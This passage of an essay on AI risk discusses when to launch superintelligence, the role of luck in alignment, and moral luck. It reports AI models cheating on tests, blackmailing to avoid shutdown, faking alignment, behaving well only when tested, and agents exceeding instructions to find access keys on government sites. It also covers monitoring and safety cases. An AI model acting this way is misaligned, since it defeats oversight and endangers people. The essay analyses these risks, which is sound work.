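Bostrom doesn't claim that this settles policy. He leaves out future generations, and he lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. For example, AI development could move into secret military programmes, or chips could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly and dangerously once it ended.

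### What the patient wants

Jan Kulveit, whose work on gradual disempowerment was discussed earlier, objected in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that no one in its surgery analogy seems to ask what the patient wants. People care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy, and they don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that concern for relatives can also be a reason not to delay, because people have ageing parents who can't wait.

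Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, argued that the person-affecting premise decides the answer before any modelling. He said that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on any slim chance of immortality, and we might not be here. Bostrom said he doesn't consider the premise the whole truth but thinks it deserves some weight. He also thinks governments already spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. Another commenter cited a survey in which people, when asked plainly, didn't rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

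The most useful objection came from a commenter who reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. That small sacrifice cuts the risk of extinction from 19% to 6%. But people wouldn't share the sacrifice equally, since about a quarter of those now alive would die during the 11 years and miss the benefits.

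The model also assumes that death is the worst that can happen. The commenter cousin_it pointed out that AI could instead leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. Suppose death is worth 0 and success would double the value of life from 6 units to 12, so that the break-even risk is 50%. If one disaster in ten were as bad as success is good, at −12, the average disaster would be worth −1.2 and the break-even risk would fall to 45%. If such fates were much worse or more common than that, they could largely determine the result.

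Other commenters asked why superintelligence should be the only hope of a longer life. Bostrom agreed that progress in anti-ageing medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

In 2003 Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion. His paper *Astronomical Waste* takes the *impersonal* view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future, and shows that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of existential catastrophe. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, raising its chance of doing so by one percentage point would be worth 1% of that time, and so would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

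We can adapt the timing formula to this view. What matters now is whether humanity survives, so we replace the death rate with the chance that something else wipes everyone out while we wait. Call this h. The best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to

h / (h + s).

If h is 0.1% a year and safety work cuts a starting risk of 20% by a tenth each year, humanity should wait until the risk is 0.9%. That would take 29 years, and about half of the people now alive would die in that time. On the person-affecting view, the wait would be eight months.

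The acceptable risk would be larger, about 4.5%, if h were 0.5% a year. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Binder also notes that selfish people who want to survive should accept even bigger risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always make humanity safer. A technique that halves the danger could persuade someone to launch years earlier.

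### Is safety worth less in a dangerous world?

The billion-year example assumes that humanity will last a very long time once it survives AI. Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) shows how much depends on this assumption. In its simplest model, the value of reducing the danger we face doesn't depend on how great that danger is, though it seems natural that reducing a greater danger would be more valuable.

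Suppose every century is equally valuable and has the same chance of extinction. If that chance is 20%, a civilisation that gets through this century can expect about five centuries in total, including this one. Removing the risk for this century alone is therefore worth

20% × 5 centuries = 1 century.

If the risk is only 1% per century, the civilisation can expect to last 100 centuries, and removing one century's risk is worth 1% × 100, which is again one century. Each percentage point removed is worth a hundred years when the risk is 1%, but only five when it is 20%. So if the risk stays at 20% per century, making AI one percentage point safer would justify a delay of about five years, not ten million.

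The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about 10,000 more, so removing this century's risk is worth 20% of that, or about 2,000 centuries. Thorstad calls the claim that the danger is temporary the time of perils hypothesis. He thinks that people who believe the risk is high and also place a very high value on reducing it generally need the hypothesis to be true. It requires some reason why the danger should fall so far and stay low. Rendall (2024) discusses one possible reason, settling space, in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad.

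Superintelligence is another candidate, since Bostrom thinks that a well-aligned one could prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. If he is right, a good singularity is worth far more to future generations, but so is ensuring that it is good. The impersonal argument for a long delay is much weaker if he is wrong.

### Is the average enough?

All these calculations compare averages, but few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, even if winning brought an extra year that raised the average above what they have now. Bostrom's explanation is that extra years become less valuable the more of them one has. When he assumes that their value declines at a moderate rate, the 97% limit falls only to about 93%.

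A more cautious person might give extra weight to the worst outcome itself. One simple way to model this is to square the probability of success:

(1 − q)² × V₁ ≥ V₀.

The 54% in the first table then falls to 32%, the 14% to 7%, and Bostrom's 97% to 83%. Jones still treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's own risk is the same. He notes that many people disagree, and their view would lead to lower limits.

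A harder problem is that nobody knows what q is. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses Scott Aaronson's suggestion that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction they would accept for the benefits of AI, which for Aaronson is 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

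Very small probabilities also cause problems when the possible future population is very large. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths if we count only people now alive, but to 10 billion if we count 10¹⁶ possible future people. With larger estimates of the future population, even crossing the road could seem too dangerous, because it has a tiny chance of setting off a global disaster. Häggström takes such calculations seriously but doesn't think they can settle the matter on their own.

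### The value of waiting to find out

Uncertainty about the risk can itself be a reason to wait. Suppose a new AI system has either a 1% or a 20% chance of causing extinction, and we think the two are equally likely. On average the risk is 10.5%. If success would raise the value of life from 6 units to 7, the break-even risk is 14%, so launching looks worthwhile:

0.895 × 7 = 6.27.

Now suppose that a year of testing would tell us which kind of system it is. We could launch the safer kind and refuse the more dangerous one, which gives

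½ × (0.99 × 7) + ½ × 6 = 6.47.

So launching now is better than never launching, but testing first is better than either. The break-even rule leaves this out because it compares only launching now with never launching. Waiting keeps both options open, but extinction would permanently remove them. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are hard to reverse. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends Jones's model to allow for pauses. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that pausing is optimal in some cases.

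But waiting is the irreversible choice for someone who dies during the test year. In Bostrom's model, safety tests can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because good results let people launch sooner.

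The benefit depends on tests that work and on people willing to act on bad results. Häggström doubts that the tests would work, because a capable AI could behave well only while being tested. Yudkowsky and Soares give much the same reason.

### Who agreed to this?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a rising bridge and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers should obviously refuse. Unlike the driver, AI companies haven't asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

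The comparison understates the possible benefit of AI, because five minutes matters far less than a cure for cancer. But the point about consent holds however large the benefit is. A surgeon who expects an operation to add ten years to a patient's life still can't perform it if the patient says no.

Medical consent doesn't transfer easily to a whole planet. If each person had a veto, nobody could build anything that affects many people. If a majority could decide, the minority would face the danger without having agreed to it. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, a response to Bostrom, Häggström suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all. Bostrom had told Kulveit that a patient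 can have the final say and still benefit from an analysis of the odds.

People with terminal illnesses haven't consented to a pause either. Their lack of consent counts equally only if exposing people to a new danger is no worse than failing to save them from an old one. Under common morality it usually is worse, but someone who cares only about the number of deaths would see no difference.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

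Several of these disputes are about facts. Evidence could show how likely a disaster is, how quickly safety work reduces that risk, whether AI can extend lives by decades or centuries, and whether governments would stick to a pause. Others are about values, including whether possible future people count, whether ruin deserves extra weight, and whether a good bet needs everyone's consent. The dispute over how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer involves both facts and values, since researchers can measure how satisfied people are with their lives, but not how good it would be to have a thousand times as much wealth.

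Jones and Bostrom disagree about both facts and values, and we can partly separate the two. With infinite consumption and 200-year lives, Jones's middle curve gives a limit on acceptable risk of 30%. Replacing the 200 years with Bostrom's 1,400, which is a claim about medicine, raises the limit to about 50%. Then removing the 1% discount on later years, which is mostly a question of value, raises it to 93%.

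People with very different values can still agree on what to do next. If safety work could halve an initial 20% risk every year, the best wait would be 2.6 years under the person-affecting formula and about seven under the impersonal one, with h at 0.1%. Both sides would therefore oppose launching today and support waiting at least 2.6 years.

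## If it goes well, will that have been luck?

Suppose people launch superintelligence, either at once or after waiting a few years, and it goes well. On the accounts of luck introduced at the start, whether they were lucky depends on how easily it could have gone badly and how much anyone controlled the outcome. Both depend on *why* it went well.

| Why it went well | Could it easily have gone badly? | Did developers control the result? |
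|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy, and almost any method works | No | Hardly, since carelessness would have worked too |
| Alignment is hard, and they solve it with a wide margin | No | Mostly |
| Alignment is hard, and a flawed method happens to hold | Yes | Partly |
| A dangerous model gives itself away by accident | Yes | No |

Pritchard would call only the last two lucky. But people who say we will "need some luck" with AI often mean the first. They don't know how hard alignment is and hope it is easy, but if it is, it was easy all along.

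### Were language models a lucky route?

In May 2026 a contributor to the website LessWrong argued that humanity had been lucky in the kind of AI it got. Large language models, which learn by predicting text, could hold a conversation long before they could threaten anyone. They also absorbed a great deal about what people value, so developers can reward examples of good behaviour and rely on the model to generalise from them, instead of having to define good behaviour in a formula. Developers can even ask a model during training whether it is picking up bad habits.

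Language models also need enormous amounts of computing power, which slows their development and limits the number of competitors. If a clever algorithm on an ordinary computer had been enough, progress would have been much harder to predict, and far more groups could have competed.

Not long ago, it was easy to imagine AI developing in a worse way. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* notes that in 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values. At the time, the most impressive systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and learned nothing about people from doing so.

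It is less clear that such systems could easily have reached general intelligence first. Text is easy to obtain and contains much of what humanity knows, so anyone trying to build a general AI had a strong reason to use it. The lucky breaks in deep learning's history mostly affected when advances happened, and the same may be true here. Language models would then be a fortunate route that developers would probably have taken anyway. Still, developers chose them because they worked, and any safety advantage was a by-product.

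Other contributors replied that we have been just as unlucky in other ways. Neural networks are opaque, whereas a program of hand-written rules would be much easier to inspect. Companies are competing at a pace that makes mistakes likely even if alignment is easy, and many of the people building AI find the danger implausible. One contributor thought the last complaint went too far, because twenty years ago people would have been glad to hear that the leading companies knew about the problem at all.

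A model can also know what people value without caring about it, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn.

The first really dangerous system may have fewer of the lucky features than the chatbots of 2023 did. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky (2023) noted that the best models of the time had learned almost everything from predicting text and very little from *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a system for its results. He thought this was favourable, since a system trained on results can gain by deceiving whoever judges them. He guessed that this would get worse, and developers have since made reinforcement learning a much bigger part of training.

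### A miracle, or ordinary good luck?

Karnofsky was replying to Yudkowsky, who had written in 2022 that humanity was almost certain to lose and should try to "die with dignity". Yudkowsky defined dignity mathematically, with a project earning one point if it doubles the odds of survival. How much a point raises the probability of survival depends on the starting odds.

| Chance of survival now | After the odds double |
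|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 67% |

Ten points would raise 0.1% to about 50%, but Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to earn that many. In his view, survival would require something close to a miracle, with experts being wrong about something fundamental in a way that made the problem easier. He thinks mistakes rarely help like this. If engineers misunderstand rockets, the rocket explodes even earlier than they feared, rather than reaching its target on half the fuel.

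Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even in a "minimal-dignity" future, in which the field of AI safety stops growing and finds no surprising insights. He argues that a takeover is a fairly specific event, so anyone who is nearly certain of it owes us a strong argument. His picture of success has two stages:

1. Developers build AI that is roughly as capable as humans and safe enough to use. Ordinary precautions might be sufficient, such as training some AIs to find faults in others and deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour.
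2. Safe systems then greatly outnumber dangerous ones. They might find a cheap method of alignment that also works for smarter AI, produce a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act, or repair so many security holes that even a very capable AI can be contained.

He admits he can't rule out the main objections. AI might shoot past the human level before anyone has safe human-level systems to help. Human-level ability might necessarily come with dangerous ambitions. Or a few dangerous systems could do irreparable damage even when safe ones outnumber them. He gives each objection less than a 50% chance of being right. If each had a 40% chance of being right and they were independent, there would be a 22% chance that all three were wrong.

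The rocket comparison works only if survival is a small target, which Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree about. Karnofsky compares imperfect safety measures to a mosquito net with large holes, which may still prevent malaria. He thinks most successful human projects look terrible up close, including the eradication of smallpox. But smallpox couldn't plan ways around vaccination, so holes in that effort mattered less than holes in our control of a clever AI might. Yudkowsky's rule about surprises also has at least one important exception, because few people expected machines to learn human concepts so easily from text.

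Only part of what Karnofsky calls luck would be luck in Pritchard's sense. Whether training naturally produces honest systems may be a fixed fact that we will discover. But whether a demonstration of danger comes in time, and whether the right officials believe it, could easily turn out either way.

### Can developers keep learning from their mistakes?

By early 2026 some researchers had become much less worried. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought existing methods would be enough. Transformer quotes his reason: "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He doesn't expect any one new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else,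 because new models are so expensive and improve so gradually.

*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) gives some evidence for this kind of optimism. Jan Leike leads an alignment team at Anthropic, and early in 2025 he was nervous. Models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were lying and cheating on programming tests, and in experiments most of them would blackmail people to avoid being switched off. By November, new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google behaved much better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Fairly simple changes to training had a large effect. Leike argues that capabilities grow in small steps, so developers can improve their safeguards the same way.

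He also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models do. They will need different methods once they can't. His plan is to build an AI as good as people at alignment research and let it solve the harder problem. A commenter on Leike's post objected that human science corrects itself partly because different researchers make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model might all make the same one.

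Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that current models are mostly well aligned, but expects alignment to get much harder. Hubinger notes that the misaligned models found so far have been easy to catch because they wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning and did melodramatic things such as blackmail. More capable models may hide bad intentions better.

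He still worries most about training AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. An AI that does well at them will have learned to gather money and influence, and it might pretend to share its developers' goals in order to keep its own. At the start of 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. He told Garriga-Alonso that a misaligned model could be dangerous without being able to take over the world. If people use it to help design the next model, it could pass on its own goals, and the developers might never notice the mistake and so never learn from it.

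Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty devised by his colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine or as hard as the Apollo programme. Even the easier case isn't entirely comforting, because many boilers exploded before engineers made steam engines safe. One explosion, on the American riverboat *Sultana* in 1865, killed more than a thousand people.

The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents came months after Leike's post. They did little damage, as he and Garriga-Alonso would expect. But they took place outside a test and were more serious than the cheating of 2025, as we would expect if Hubinger is right.

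Effort might also make a large difference. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, thinks that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. If he is right, a good outcome after such an effort would owe much less to luck than the same outcome without it.

### What does survival so far prove?

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that some nuclear disasters failed to happen for reasons unrelated to control, or even because control broke down. He disagrees with the common view that governments must have nuclear weapons under control because nobody has exploded one in war since 1945. He argues that forgetting these cases makes governments overconfident.

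In 1961 an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke apart over North Carolina. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. During the false alarm of 1983, the Soviet officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the satellite warning was wrong. He later suggested that colleagues with purely military training might have passed it on. Both outcomes look as if they could easily have been different, though we can't be sure, since Petrov's superiors might have spotted the error even if he had passed the warning on.

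The clean record is still evidence. The table shows how likely 81 years without a nuclear attack would be at different levels of danger.

| Chance of an attack each year | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 5% | 1.6% |

So the record makes a risk of 5% a year hard to believe, but it favours 0.1% over 1% by a factor of only about two. Close calls can help distinguish the two lower rates, since a safer system should have fewer of them.

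The fact that we have survived AI so far is much weaker evidence. Until recently, no AI was capable of taking over the world, whatever its goals. We were therefore almost certain to survive whether alignment was easy or nearly impossible, so our survival barely favours either view.

There may be another reason to distrust a clean record. In 2010 the astronomer Milan Ćirković, with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, described an *anthropic shadow* over the evidence about great catastrophes. Nobody can look back on a disaster that left no observers, so such disasters will seem rarer than they are. Suppose that a catastrophe happens with probability P and that observers survive it with probability Q. Among the worlds that still have observers, the share that have been through it is

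PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P and Q are both 10%, this comes to 1.1%. Survivors who estimated the danger by counting past catastrophes would therefore underestimate it by a factor of nine. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

Critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, deny that this should make us think the world is more dangerous than its history suggests. An example shows why they may be right, at least about dangers that threaten people who already exist. Suppose there are many inhabited planets, with the same number of people in every century, and that civilisation on every planet has the same chance of ending each century, either 1% or 50%. You live in the eleventh century. Your civilisation had a 90% chance of surviving the first ten if the risk is low and a 0.1% chance if it is high. SIA therefore favours the low risk by about 930 to 1. SSA also divides by the total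 number of people in each case, which is 50 times higher if the risk is low, so it still favours the low risk by about 19 to 1.

Survival is evidence of safety under both rules here because people were alive in the earlier centuries who might have died. The anthropic shadow is a bigger problem for dangers that could have prevented observers from ever evolving, such as an asteroid that sterilised the early Earth. It gives us little reason to discount the nuclear record, especially since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors to remember it.

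akarlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, extends the idea into the future, while granting that philosophers dispute this step. Worlds that survive advanced AI will contain far more observers, some of them perhaps in simulations of our time, so we should expect to be in one of those worlds. If AI is both close and very dangerous, something short of extinction will probably delay it, such as a war over Taiwan that destroys the best chip factories. One commenter compared this to believing in magical protection. Another said that a delay of five years wouldn't add nearly enough observers for the argument to work, and that it would take more like a thousand.

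We shouldn't count on such protection. The argument assumes that we are a random sample from observers who may never exist. Even if the argument were sound, most people now alive could still die.

### From luck to reliability

A good outcome isn't luck if it would have happened despite the usual accidents and mistakes. Developers can make such an outcome more likely by stopping when a safeguard fails and by proving that a system is safe before they continue.

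In September 2026, OpenAI halted training hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). In one case the agents found keys for developers' access to Department of Education data, and in another they took public information from the financial regulator and posted it elsewhere. They don't seem to have revealed anything private. It was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and the company said it expected to need more halts. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company also decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns.

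The pause shows that a leading company can stop at short notice, but it was voluntary and came after the incidents. A month earlier, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some of their work but neither was stopping. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A safeguard that depends on a company's goodwill during a race could easily fail.

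Training resumed at the start of October under stricter rules. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI also wants to write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power use similar documents. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to explain why a disaster won't happen. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level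 of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

A good test record can't replace such an argument. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a single failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly

3/*n*.

If an AI passes a thousand tests without failing, this shows only that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. To show that it fails less than once in a million times, it would have to pass three million tests without failing, all similar to real use. An AI that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every one.

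Developers can also monitor AI while it works. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, only 1% of those actions get past both. If they miss the same actions, 10% get past both, and the second monitor adds no protection even though it makes the system look safer.

Monitoring is becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that let people catch an AI doing something undesirable. In pre-release tests of the most advanced models for the UK's AI Security Institute, they found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. They don't conclude that monitoring has stopped working. But the ease of overseeing early language models was one of the luckier features of AI's development, and developers can't assume it will last.

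### Would success excuse the gamble?

Suppose a company recklessly risks everyone's lives, and the result is wonderful. The general problem is whether luck can affect how we should judge people morally. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel raised it in a pair of 1976 papers on what Williams called "moral luck".

Nagel points out that we blame a negligent driver who kills a child far more than an equally negligent driver who meets nobody on the road, although neither controls who is there. The same problem would arise if ten developers on ten planets each took a 10% risk of extinction on the same evidence, and nine succeeded while one destroyed its world. Since all ten made the same decision, it seems better to say that all ten acted recklessly, and that one also has a catastrophe to answer for, than to excuse the nine because they succeeded. Nagel doubted that the puzzle has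 a neat solution, because so much of what we judge people for, including their characters and the situations they face, is beyond their control.

A single success would be only weak evidence that the gamble was never very reckless, just as survival to 2100 would barely favour the sceptical forecasters over the worried ones.

How the developers reached their decision would tell us much more than the outcome would. They deserve credit whatever happened if they had good evidence that the risk was low, but they were reckless if they didn't check, even if the true risk was tiny.

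Williams comes closer to letting success justify a gamble. He imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. Only success can justify the choice, and the painter can't know beforehand whether he will succeed. Williams adds that the kind of luck matters, because a lack of talent would show that the project itself was a mistake, while an injury that stopped him painting would leave us not knowing whether he was right to go.

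The same distinction applies to AI. A company could say that the outcome vindicated its project if its alignment method worked, but not if the method was useless and an unrelated power cut stopped the dangerous model in time.

However, the painter took a risk mainly with his own life and his family's, and Williams accepted that even if he succeeded, he might have no justification to offer the family he left. A company that risked eight billion people's lives without asking them would owe an explanation to far more people, including those who benefited, such as patients its AI had cured.
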